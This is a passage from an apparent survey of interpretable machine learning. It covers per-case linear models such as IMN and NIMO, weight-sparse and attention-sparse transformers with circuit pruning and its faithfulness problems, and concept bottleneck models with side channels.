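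Raising x₁ from 2 to 3 changes the network's prediction from 14 to 15, and raising x₂ from 4 to 5 instead changes it from 14 to 17. A reader who saw only the coefficients, 7 and 0, would expect 21 and 14. The predictions differ from these because the coefficients change with the input. At (3, 4), for example, the coefficient of x₁ is 5, and 5 × 3 = 15. The derivative includes this change. For x₁, the coefficient is 7 and the rewriting terms come to 2 × (−3) = −6, so the true effect is 1. For x₂, the coefficient is 0 and the rewriting terms come to 2 × 1.5 = 3, so the true effect is 3.

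Hammer and colleagues add that the L1 penalty makes this worse, because it encourages the network to put all the weight on one coefficient. They are right about the general tendency, but their example does not quite show it, since 7 and 0 add up to 7, while the true coefficients add up to only 4. The coefficients that reach 14 with the smallest penalty are 0 and 3.5, because each unit of coefficient on x₂ adds 4 to the prediction and each unit on x₁ adds only 2. The penalty favours whichever feature has the largest absolute value for that input. If every feature is between −1 and 1, it favours the intercept.

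### Making the coefficients predict nearby cases

One remedy is to penalise the squared difference between each coefficient and the corresponding derivative. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used such a penalty in 2018. Hammer and colleagues decided against it because the slope of a deep network can fluctuate over tiny distances, so it may reflect noise instead of the broader trend. They also wanted to avoid computing derivatives of derivatives during training, which takes a lot of memory and time.

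Their alternative, local fidelity regularisation, checks whether the coefficients written for one case also work for cases close to it:

1. Take a training case x and a neighbouring case from the same class, or with a similar answer if the answers are numbers.
2. Pick a random point on the straight line between them.
3. Run the whole network at that point, and separately apply the coefficients written for x to the same point.
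4. Average the squared difference between the two results over several such points, multiply it by a number γ, and add it to the training loss.

In the example above, let x be (2, 4) and the new point be (3, 4). The whole network returns 15, while the coefficients 7 and 0 give 21, so the squared difference is 36. The coefficients 1 and 3 give 15, so the squared difference is zero.

Raising γ forces each linear model to hold for nearby inputs too, which limits how much the network's function can curve. In this respect γ resembles the β used to rank the earlier hypernetwork's target networks by complexity. Hammer and colleagues choose γ with a score that weights predictive performance and the reduction in the squared difference equally.

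A test of the method used noisy data from the function y = 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂. The true effect of the first feature is 1 + x₂ and that of the second is 1 + x₁, so both vary from case to case. The table shows the results for one case, with x₁ = −0.095 and x₂ = −0.333.

| | True value | IMN | IMN with local fidelity regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.968 | 0.593 | 0.968 |
| Effect of x₁ | 0.667 | −0.005 | 0.656 |
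| Effect of x₂ | 0.905 | 0.009 | 0.913 |
| Mean squared error on test data | 0.0100 (lowest possible) | 0.0115 | 0.0118 |

The two networks predict almost equally well, but a reader of the plain IMN would conclude that neither feature matters. Both features are between −1 and 1 here, so the L1 penalty favours the intercept, and the network put nearly all of the prediction there. This is one arbitrarily chosen case from one training run. When Hammer and colleagues used TabResNet as the deep network, the plain IMN's errors were smaller, with effects of 0.488 and 0.702. The regularised version gave 0.567 and 0.904, so its first effect was still about 15% too low.

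They also reran XAI-Bench with ten random seeds. Their main measure, scaled infidelity, is roughly the squared error from treating the coefficients as local slopes. On a dataset with a step-like function, regularisation reduced it from 3.95 to 0.13, while LIME scored 3.20. With three other kinds of deep network, it also fell but stayed above 2.3. Some improvement was to be expected, because regularisation minimises a similar quantity. On measures that depend only on how an explanation ranks the features, the two versions of IMN mostly did about equally well.

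A correct local slope can still be a poor explanation. If a bank refuses to lend to anyone below a certain income, a slightly higher income would not help a borrower far below that threshold. The correct slope for income is then zero, even though income is the reason for the refusal.

### When one linear model would do

Hammer and colleagues measured accuracy on seven real datasets. The table gives the average AUROC and the result on Christine, a dataset with 1,636 features.

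| Method | Average of seven datasets | Christine |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 0.829 | 0.818 |
| Random forest | 0.828 | 0.808 |
| Logistic regression | 0.820 | 0.787 |
| IMN with local fidelity regularisation | 0.818 | 0.752 |
| IMN | 0.808 | 0.787 |
| TabResNet | 0.787 | 0.761 |

Regularisation improved IMN on five of the seven datasets, and Hammer and colleagues conclude that it does not sacrifice accuracy for explainability. Christine is an exception. Tuning selected γ = 20 there, although a smaller value such as 0.5 gave better test results. They attribute this to unstable tuning on datasets with very many features, and suggest a longer search or averaging over several runs.

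Logistic regression uses the same coefficients for everybody and needs no hypernetwork, yet it scores slightly higher on average than the regularised IMN. On these datasets, the Rashomon set apparently contains a single linear model that performs about as well as the IMN, and a reader would be better off with that model.

This doesn't hold everywhere. Hammer and colleagues left out the largest datasets because they needed too much computing, and concentrated on ones where standard methods score relatively low. In the wider comparison by Kadra and colleagues, logistic regression scored only 0.797 on positions from the board game jungle chess, while IMN scored 0.978. On a particle physics dataset, logistic regression scored 0.683 and IMN 0.823. Writing a linear model for each case is worth considering for data like these, where a single linear model does much worse.

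### Heart recordings, counterfactuals and shared coefficients

Thambawita, Isaksen and colleagues (2026) applied the method to electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, in *ECG-IMN*. At the lower of their two sampling rates, a ten-second recording contains 12,000 numbers, and the hypernetwork writes a coefficient for each. They trained it to distinguish normal recordings from four kinds of abnormal ones. For heart attacks, the AUROC was 0.963, compared with 0.970 for a black-box network, and the gap was below 0.02 on the other tasks.

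Because 12,000 coefficients are too many to read, Thambawita and colleagues add up the contributions within short windows, such as half a second, and colour the recording by the totals. Positive and negative contributions in the same window cancel out. The researchers see this cancellation as a way to remove noise, but it could also hide conflicting evidence. They have not yet compared the highlighted parts with those doctors would mark. They trained the network with an L1 penalty and no check on local fidelity, so its coefficients may have the same fault as those of the original IMN. Three of them were among the researchers who later described that fault and suggested extending the remedy to electrocardiograms.

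Marszalek and colleagues use the coefficients to produce counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would change the outcome. For instance, a refused borrower might learn how much less debt would have led to approval. Their model, HyConEx, subtracts the coefficients it has written for another class from the input. It is trained to produce a result that the network assigns to that class, that is close to the original input, and that is typical of the class.

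Anyone can check such an explanation by running the network on the new case. On four datasets with two classes, the outcome changed as intended at least 97.5% of the time. HyConEx had a lower AUROC than IMN on 13 of 18 datasets and a higher one on 4, so the extra demands probably reduce accuracy. They also require each number to be both a coefficient, which is the effect per unit of a feature, and a counterfactual, which is the amount by which to change that feature. There is no obvious reason why one number should be right for both.

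Xu, Negri and Roth (2025), in *NIMO*, object that IMN has no baseline coefficient that applies to everyone. Their model gives each feature one global coefficient βⱼ and lets a network adjust it for each case:

f(x) = β₀ + Σⱼ xⱼβⱼ(1 + gⱼ(x₋ⱼ)).

x₋ⱼ stands for all the features except feature j, so the adjustment to feature j's coefficient cannot depend on feature j itself. The adjustment gⱼ is zero when all the other features are at their averages. For a case where every feature is at its average, βⱼ is therefore exactly the effect of a small change in feature j.

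For other cases, the adjusted coefficient can be very different from the true effect, because a change in one feature alters the adjustments to the others. Xu and colleagues include these terms in their formula for the derivative, and one of their own test functions shows how large they can be:

y = 3x₁(1 + tanh(10x₂)) − 3x₂(1 + sin(−2x₁)).

The global coefficient of x₂ is −3. For a case with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the adjusted coefficient is about −0.3. The true effect of a small change in x₂ is about +30, because the coefficient of x₁ changes rapidly with x₂. Both coefficients of x₂ therefore give the wrong direction for the effect.

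NIMO did well with little data. With 200 training examples and five features, its error on synthetic data was 0.024, against 0.137 for IMN and 3.164 for an ordinary linear method. Those tests favoured NIMO because the synthetic functions had the same structure as the model. NIMO can't represent a term such as x², in which a feature's effect depends on that feature's own value, unless the user adds x² to the data as a separate feature.

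### Readable coefficients from an unreadable network

Kadra and colleagues describe their hypernetwork as non-interpretable and the linear models it writes as interpretable. People disagree about what to call the combination.

Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026) defend this kind of design in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*. They call a model readable if it uses a simple operation, such as a sum, to combine features people understand with coefficients it computes itself. An IMN meets this definition when its features have clear meanings. An ordinary deep network also ends with a weighted sum, but of internal features that nobody has named. Lobet and Chiaromonte argue that it is better to have the black box in the coefficients than in the features, because people then only need to work out how the model combines features they already understand.

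One of their experiments shows how little the definition guarantees. They trained networks of this form to decide whether a picture contained a triangle, with one coefficient for each pixel. When a simple final stage produced the coefficients, the network classified the pictures accurately, but its coefficients located the triangles hardly better than chance. Versions that had to build up the coefficients as a spatial map located the triangles much better, and marking the triangles in just 25 training pictures improved these versions substantially. Lobet and Chiaromonte accept that coefficients can produce the prediction without picking out anything relevant, and that a designer needs further constraints to prevent this.

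The main objection is that the coefficients remain unexplained. If debt has a coefficient of −0.8 for one borrower and −0.2 for another, the first can reasonably ask why the same debt counts four times as much against them, and the only complete answer is the deep network's full computation. The model also fails Lipton's test of whether a person could run it by hand, because a person could do the final sum but couldn't calculate the coefficients.

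The hypernetwork for the L1 norm was just as hard to read, but this mattered less because readers could discard it once it had generated a target network, which handled every later input by itself. An IMN needs its hypernetwork for every prediction, so the hypernetwork is part of the model that people are trying to understand.

Another way to get a linear model for each case is to fit one directly to similar cases in the training data. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) describes a method that does this by giving more weight to training cases that resemble the new one. People can examine why the model has its coefficients, because they are the ones that best fit those cases. However, the method has to fit a separate model for every new case, and people still have to trust its measure of similarity, which can come from a large collection of decision trees. Researchers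 are still developing local linear models for tabular data, as in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026).

A plain IMN is interpretable by construction only in a very weak sense, because its design exposes the last multiplication and addition and constrains nothing else. Local fidelity regularisation strengthens the claim by training the coefficients to predict what the network does near the input. A reader can test the coefficients by changing a feature and running the network again. A borrower can use them to see which small changes would affect the decision. They are much less useful to a regulator, who would still have to analyse the deep network to learn how the bank's model treats borrowers in general.

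## Transformers with few connections

People also call a network simple when it has few connections, meaning that most of its weights are exactly zero. This kind of simplicity doesn't require a hypernetwork, because a training program can set weights to zero directly. Limiting the connections also constrains the whole computation, whereas the coefficients of an IMN show only its last step. The main experiments use transformers.

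A transformer reads a text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. It keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and each place in the list is a channel. Each layer in turn reads from these channels and adds to them. The neurons in a feedforward layer work on one token at a time. Attention layers, which each contain several heads, move information between tokens. A head computes a query, a key and a value for every token. It compares a token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the results into shares that add up to 1, and uses the shares to average the values. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, almost no weight is zero, so each neuron reads from every channel and writes to every channel.

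### Keeping only the largest weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained sparse transformers on Python code. They started with a dense network and, after each step of gradient descent, kept only the weights with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix, setting the rest to zero. They steadily reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training, until only about one in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models.

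Suppose a table has four weights and the program may keep the two with the largest absolute values. If a step produces 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the program keeps 0.9 and −0.7 and sets the other two to zero. It still computes gradients for the weights at zero, so a lost connection can return. If later steps change the second weight to −0.2 and the next step moves the third to 0.3, the third replaces the second.

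A neuron with only a few connections cannot spread one concept over hundreds of channels, so Gao and colleagues expected training to represent each concept separately. A network with fewer weights also has a shorter description, although training never measures its length. If one weight in 1,000 is kept, recording which connections exist takes about 11 bits per kept connection.

The model's weights are sparse with one exception, a dense table that lists how likely each token is to follow each other token. The model adds these scores to its predictions, so the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs. The table has about four million entries, but each one is easy to understand.

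### Finding the circuit for a task

Even a very sparse model has too many connections to read in full. Gao and colleagues therefore wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of Python code, and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and another is to track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

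The circuits consist of nodes and edges. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. The pruning program gives every node a switch. Switching a node off fixes its activation at its average over the training data, which is called mean ablation. The program adjusts the switches to reduce the sum of the task loss and a penalty for each node left on. The target loss is 0.15, which a circuit reaches if it gives every correct answer a probability of 86%.

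Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges as those of a dense model with the same loss on ordinary Python code. Removing a circuit and leaving everything else in place severely damaged the sparse model's performance on the circuit's task, so the model depended on those nodes.

Counting edges favours sparse models, though. If ten nodes take input from ten others, a dense network has 100 edges between them, while a sparse network might have a dozen. Fewer edges make a circuit easier to trace, but the sixteenfold difference does not show that the sparse model uses fewer nodes.

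### Closing a string

Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple and spending about a day of a researcher's time on each. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) sets out how it works:

1. The opening token activates one residual channel if the mark is single and another if it is double.
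2. Two neurons in the first feedforward layer combine these channels. One is positive for both kinds of mark, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
3. A later attention head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. The final token therefore takes nearly all its information from the opening mark and ignores the text in between.
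4. The type arrives at the final token, where a positive number raises the probability of a double mark and a negative number raises that of a single one.

For example, suppose the opening mark gets a share of 0.95 and the other tokens have a value of 0. If the type is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the final token receives 0.95 or −0.95.

The two neurons, the key channel and the value channel have 41 edges connecting them to the network, and the circuit uses 9 of these. Because there are so few edges to check, Gao and colleagues are optimistic that somebody could work out this circuit without knowing the task. They also looked at what the nodes do in the rest of the training data, and found that some have a single meaning throughout but others don't.

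### A mistake predicted from a circuit

Another task is to decide whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. The model's circuit does this by averaging rather than counting. Each opening bracket activates a detector. One attention head attends equally to every token, so its output is proportional to the number of opening brackets divided by the number of tokens. A second head checks whether this average is above a threshold, and if it is, the model closes two brackets.

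Suppose the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, one opening bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so the threshold separates them. After 40 tokens, two opening brackets give an average of only 0.05, which is below the threshold, so the model should wrongly close a nested list with a single bracket.

Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit and then found it in the complete, unpruned model. Long lists caused the same mistake in dense models of similar ability. The researchers also predicted that unmatched opening brackets in a comment would raise the average, and such a comment made the model close a flat list with two brackets. These predictions are better evidence than the size of the circuit, because they concern inputs unlike the ones used to find it and could easily have failed.

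The diagram of this circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but the circuit's channels also have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The diagram leaves out another 59 channels and neurons with a further 1,217 edges. The researchers also removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. They doubt that anyone could make much progress on this circuit without examples of the task. They only partly explain the third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string.

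### What sparsity costs

Gao and colleagues also plotted the average size of the circuits against the loss on Python code for models of different widths and sparsities. The plot gives a measured Pareto frontier between capability and one form of interpretability. At a fixed width, allowing fewer non-zero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Widening the model without adding non-zero weights improved both, because training then had more places to put each connection, and each neuron needed fewer of them. More training data lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

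A sparse model can therefore predict as well as a given dense model if it is wide enough, but Gao and colleagues estimate that training and running such a model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as a dense model of comparable ability. If one weight in 1,000 is non-zero, a program that multiplies by every weight, including the zeros, does 1,000 multiplications for every useful one. Skipping the zeros is hard on current chips, which get most of their speed from hardware that multiplies solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, that hardware does about 989 trillion operations a second, and the rest of the chip does about 60 trillion. Training is also difficult because the program needs gradients for the missing connections to decide which to bring back.

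Better software would make models with scattered weights more efficient, but Gao and colleagues think such models can never be as efficient as dense ones. The researchers also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. When announcing *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao said the aim was a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3 from 2020, not a way to train the most advanced models.

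Limiting the number of active neurons, instead of the number of weights, may involve a smaller trade-off. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on simple stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, but only eight can be active for each token. A language model wrote a description of what activates a neuron, then used it to predict which new passages would activate that neuron. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model's neurons and 60.5% for those of a dense model with the same loss, compared with 50% for guessing. The dense model had only 1,024 neurons in each layer, so the more readable model again had to be wider. The sparse model's neurons are easier to describe than to trace, because each one still reads from and writes to all 256 residual channels.

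A sparse model might also help to explain an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between it and a dense model. They changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, which then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second task.

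In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate each weight table in a trained model by the product of two sparse tables, instead of training a sparse model from the start. The numbers passed from the first table to the second become new units, each with relatively few connections on either side. After further training of the non-zero weights, their version of GPT-2 Small had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model they trained to be sparse from the start with the same number of non-zero weights (26.77 million). Their method used 20.6 million tokens, and the sparse training used 2.9 billion.

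That saving depends on already having GPT-2, since the 20.6 million tokens do not include the ones OpenAI used to train it. Both models were also only about 68% sparse, whereas Gao and colleagues kept only one weight in 1,000. On two of four tasks, removing the circuit that Yan and colleagues had found in the sparsely trained model did little or no harm, so the model must have been doing those tasks some other way.

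### Small circuits that may be unfaithful

A program that searches for the smallest circuit with a low loss may assemble one that works but does not match what the full model does. In 2026, a researcher repeated the OpenAI experiment on simple English stories to see whether this happens.

The main result mostly held up with circuit size measured in nodes, which removes the advantage sparse models get from counting edges. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model for choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, and for a harder version of that task with two names. Only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits for deciding whether a sentence should end in a question mark.

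But pruning could also find circuits for skills that there was no reason to expect the model to have. The researcher changed the pronoun task so that the correct word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes performed this task with over 95% accuracy. The real task needed about 10 nodes, so the altered one was harder, but 30 nodes is still a very small circuit.

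Circuits for sensible tasks also differed from the models they came from. In one full model, an attention head attended strongly to the name when predicting the pronoun. Pruning removed all the queries and keys the head used for this, so the head averaged over all the tokens instead. The circuit still worked because the remaining value channels hardly responded to anything except names. Some nodes also changed meaning. One was active for male names in the full model but for female names in the pruned one, and another detected questions only after pruning.

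The most worrying result came from testing pruned circuits on new inputs. In a prompt such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him", because it refers to Leo. The researcher pruned using only prompts with one male and one female name, so a circuit could get the right answer either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The full model was right on 81% of prompts where both names had the same gender, so it was not relying on the second rule. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of those produced circuits that gave almost no probability to the right answer on same-gender prompts, as the second rule would.

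Part of the problem is that transformers repeatedly normalise the residual stream, rescaling it to a standard size. Suppose the stream in a full model has size 10 and the part that favours the right answer has size 1, a tenth of the total. If pruning shrinks the stream to 0.5 and the useful part to 0.2, that part is now two fifths of the total. Rescaling then makes it four times as strong as in the full model, though the circuit has computed nothing extra. When the researcher held the scale at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger.

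Another researcher replied that the same thing happens with networks split into weight components. If a program can remove any combination of nodes, it can find one whose effects cancel in exactly the right way. The suggested remedy is to remove random combinations of the nodes outside the circuit, or combinations chosen to be difficult for it, because a circuit that works only when a particular combination is removed will then fail.

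The discussion also covered an older finding that pruning can get good results on image tasks even from a network with random weights. Nobody had trained those weights, so the finding is a warning that a working circuit may come from the search and not from the model. One commenter mistook it for the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large untrained network contains small ones that would train well on their own, but later withdrew the point.

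The researcher acknowledged that all of this is evidence against the pruning method more than against sparse training. The replication also switched nodes off by setting them to zero, which gave smaller circuits than mean ablation. The researcher later suspected that mean ablation would have been more faithful, though the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would then have had about 100 nodes.

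Gao and colleagues used mean ablation, which fixes each node outside the circuit at its average value. They concede that their circuits fail a stricter test, causal scrubbing, in which each of those nodes can take any value it has in the training data. The evidence is stronger for the bracket circuit than for the others because the mistakes that circuit implied also occurred in the unpruned model.

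### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided the pruning problem by removing one weight at a time and leaving the rest of the model intact. They tested samples of non-zero weights from the feedforward layers of four models and recorded where in a text each removal changed the predictions most. They then gave those places to a language model, which wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess about when the weight matters. For one weight, the best function checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

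They scored each function by removing a weight and then restoring it only in some places in the text. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only where it matters according to the function reduces that increase to 0.0001, the function accounts for 90% of the effect. Restoring it only in the other places then leaves an increase of 0.0009, so those places account for 10%. The score is the smaller of 90% and 100% − 10%, here 90%. A weight counts as interpretable if its best function scores at least 75% and applies to no more than half of the text.

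| Model | Same text | One new piece of text | Ten new pieces (robust) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (OpenAI) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense, general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models come from the replication described above and have the same architecture, which makes them the fairest comparison. The sparse one has about six times the share of robustly explained weights that the dense one has. The two dense models lose most of their apparently interpretable weights in the last column, which means that many of those weights had passed by chance.

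According to the abstract, 12 to 31% of the weights in sparse models have a short description, which is more than the robust shares of 9.6 and 15.0%. A weight passes the robust test only if its average score over ten new pieces of text is reliably above the bar, which is stricter than a check on one piece. The abstract's range lies between the robust shares and the shares for one new piece of text, so it presumably reflects a looser cut-off or a selected group of weights. For instance, weights with a large effect on the loss do better than average, and about a quarter of them pass the robust test in the sparse models.

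Using a different language model to write the functions also changed the percentages by up to 30 points, although the order of the four models stayed the same. Short functions cannot capture every clear role. One weight in the quotation-mark circuit scored −0.98 when the functions could use only the current token, and 0.83 when they could also use a few previous tokens.

These results, which don't rely on pruned circuits, support the view that sparse training makes individual weights more meaningful. But at least 85% of the non-zero weights in both sparse models have no robust description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also point out that their functions describe when a weight matters, not what it computes.

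### Removing weights after training

Removing weights from a finished model is common and takes much less compute than sparse training. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether it also gives smaller circuits, using vision transformers that sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights and then trained the models further to recover accuracy. The original model was right 83.7% of the time. The versions with 70% of their weights removed stayed within a few percentage points of that, and those with 90% removed fell to about 62%.

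For each of 100 classes, Zhang looked for the smallest set of nodes that could reproduce the model's own decisions about whether a picture belonged to the class. Zhang also stopped normalisation from amplifying whatever remained, which closes one of the loopholes found in the replication. Without this, the pruned models' circuits could look smaller than the original's.

| | Original | 70% of weights removed | 90% of weights removed |
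|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes in an average circuit | 15.0% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Share of the remaining weights in an average circuit | 22.8% | 24.2% | 24.9% |

The pruned circuits had three to nine times fewer weights than the original ones, but only because the whole model had fewer, and they used slightly more nodes. A circuit with 15% of the nodes has about 11,000 of them, too many for anyone to read as they can the 12-node circuit for quotation marks.

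The weights in a circuit do matter for recognizing its class. When Zhang removed 70% of the model's weights without further training, accuracy on American alligators fell from 92% to 48%. Restoring the weights in the alligator circuit brought accuracy back to 92%. Across all classes, restoring the circuit's weights recovered 93% of the model's lost confidence in the right class, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere recovered at most 42%.

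This doesn't contradict the results on Python code, since those models were far sparser and had been sparse for much of their training. Zhang suggests that sparse training can organise a computation around the few connections available, whereas pruning removes weights from a computation already spread across many connections. Training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from scratch would test this, but Zhang has not done so.

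*When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2025) is more positive about pruning. It reports "sweet spots" at which pruned vision models are more interpretable, as judged by methods that highlight the influential parts of a picture. Zhang gives a reason to be careful with such measures. One common test deletes the highlighted pixels and checks how fast the model loses confidence. Pruned models lost confidence faster, which would normally mean better highlighting, but they had become more fragile and also lost confidence faster when the pixels were deleted in random order.

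### Fewer connections between tokens

The links that attention makes between tokens can also be removed. In a dense transformer, each head gives at least a little weight to every earlier token. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2026) adds a gate to each of these links in a trained model. Each gate is either open or closed, and the query and key set the probability that it opens. Further training reduces the expected number of open gates.

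The hypernetwork of Liao and colleagues penalizes complexity with a fixed coefficient, β. Draye and colleagues instead fix the highest loss they will accept and adjust the coefficient automatically. It rises while the loss is below the limit, which increases the pressure to close gates, and falls when the loss is above it.

| Model | Parameters | Loss before | Loss after | Links still active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
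| GPT-2 | 124 million | 3.48 | 3.501 | 0.22% |
| OLMo | 7 billion | 2.24 | 2.287 | 0.44% |

They describe this as retaining the original loss, which is nearly right. The increases in loss correspond to perplexity increases of about 2% and 5%, and the larger model did about as well as before on a range of standard tests. This is a much better trade-off than sparse weights offer, and the method works on a model far larger than any that Gao and colleagues trained.

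The circuits also became simpler. When GPT-2 had to continue a repeated string of letters, it took 61 attention heads to explain 90% of its preference for the right letter. After the extra training, it took nine, and each token in those heads drew on only one earlier token. On four other tasks, the circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links. The reduction in heads is stronger evidence of simpler circuits, because a model that has lost over 99% of its links will have few in any circuit.

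Some caution is also due because, for each model, Draye and colleagues report the way of switching parts off that gave the smallest circuits. The replication on English stories showed that choosing a method by circuit size can favour unfaithful methods. Draye and colleagues also trained on short texts (64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo) and have not explored tasks that need dense or long-range attention. The method does not apply to the feedforward layers or make any weights sparse, so although a reader can see which tokens a head connects, what the model does with the information still depends on billions of dense weights.

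## Models whose internal units have names

A network with few connections is easier to trace, but a reader still has to work out what each unit represents. Researchers can instead choose concepts in advance and make the network predict through units that represent them. The model is then "simple" in the sense that its answer depends on a list of named scores, even if the network that produces them is complicated.

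### Scores that a person can correct

The standard design is the concept bottleneck model, described by Koh, Nguyen and colleagues in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). It predicts the concepts first, then uses only those predictions to produce the answer. Suppose a model grades arthritis from a knee X-ray on a scale from 0 to 4, using two concepts, bone spurs and a narrowed joint. With the usual set-up, as in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), it works like this:

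1. A neural network turns the X-ray into one number for each concept, say 2.2 for bone spurs and −1.4 for narrowing.
2. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns these into scores between 0 and 1, here 0.9 and 0.2.
3. A final stage computes the grade as 0.5 + 1.5 × spurs + 2 × narrowing = 0.5 + 1.35 + 0.4 = 2.25.

If a doctor sees that the joint is clearly narrowed and changes the score of 0.2 to 1, the grade rises by 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, to 3.85. The doctor can work this out before making the change. The weights 1.5 and 2 are the same for every patient, unlike the coefficients of an IMN. The network that produces the scores from the X-ray is still a black box, so the doctor can check the scores against the image but can't see how the network computes them.

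Training these models requires concept labels as well as correct answers, with one loss for each. On the tasks Koh and colleagues tried, the models were about as accurate as ordinary networks and also predicted the concepts well.

A score can carry information beyond the concept it is named for, a problem researchers call concept leakage. Suppose the network gives bone spurs a score of 0.98 in older patients and 0.92 in younger ones. Both scores mean that spurs are present, but the final stage can use the difference to estimate age. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 prevents this form of leakage.

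A network may also predict a concept from the wrong part of the input. Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, applied post hoc interpretability methods to trained bottleneck models and found that their concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because post hoc methods can also mislead, but a model could have this problem even if it scored high on concept accuracy.

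### When the list is incomplete

The model gives two patients with the same concept scores the same grade. If their true grades are 2 and 3, and the difference comes from cartilage damage that isn't on the list of concepts, the model can do no better than predict 2.5 for both, however long it is trained. Adding cartilage damage to the list would help, but somebody would have to label it in every training example, and for a task like predicting text nobody can write a complete list.

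The usual remedy is to add a side channel for information that the named units don't carry, as Barbiero and colleagues did with their residual. In the example, the grade becomes 0.5 + 1.5 × spurs + 2 × narrowing + z, where the network computes z for each X-ray. Setting z to −0.25 for one patient and 0.75 for the other makes both grades correct.

Nothing restricts z to the missing information. Like the intercept of an IMN, z could contain the whole answer, and correcting a concept would then not change that answer. In a milder case, z repeats part of what a concept expresses, so a doctor who corrects the narrowing score leaves the old, mistaken reading in z. Koh and colleagues say this is why nobody can cleanly intervene on one concept in a model with a side channel.

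A model can need a side channel even when its list of concepts is complete. As the earlier example of an additive model showed, a weighted sum of two concepts cannot return 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. A side channel can supply two extra terms, "the first without the second" and "the second without the first", which add up to the required output.

### Measuring how much the side channel decides

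Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, take this last example from their own work, and they also propose a way to detect the problem. They run a model normally, then run it again with the side channel fixed at a value that is the same for every input, such as its average over the training data. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which the two predictions agree. If 600 of 1,000 agree, the score is 60%. (The formula they use for sampling error gives a margin of about 4 points either way in this case, although they state 2.)

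An older measure, the completeness score, estimates how much of the information needed for the task is in the concepts. A model that doesn't use its concepts can still get a perfect score if its side channel contains no information beyond what is in the concepts. The independence score would detect this, but it is less reliable when one answer is very common, because a model that nearly always gives that answer will rarely change it, whatever the side channel does.

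To raise the score, Debot and Marra add a penalty to the training loss, equal to a weight β times the difference between the probabilities from the two runs. They tested it with several designs on two datasets:

- CelebA has about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, labelled with attributes such as blond hair. The models had to predict whether a person was labelled male, young or attractive from the other attributes, which are not enough to settle it.
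- MNIST-Addition asks for the sum of two handwritten digits. The concepts identify the digits, so they are sufficient.

Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the side channel, even for adding digits, which some of them could have done without it. With the penalty, models whose final stage was a neural network learned to add accurately from the concepts alone. Models with a more readable final stage, such as a weighted sum, could be accurate or independent of the side channel, but not both. The exception was one rule-based model, which could express the right rules but had failed to learn them. It became almost perfect on both counts when Debot and Marra supplied rules from a decision tree, so some of the apparent trade-off was a failure of training.

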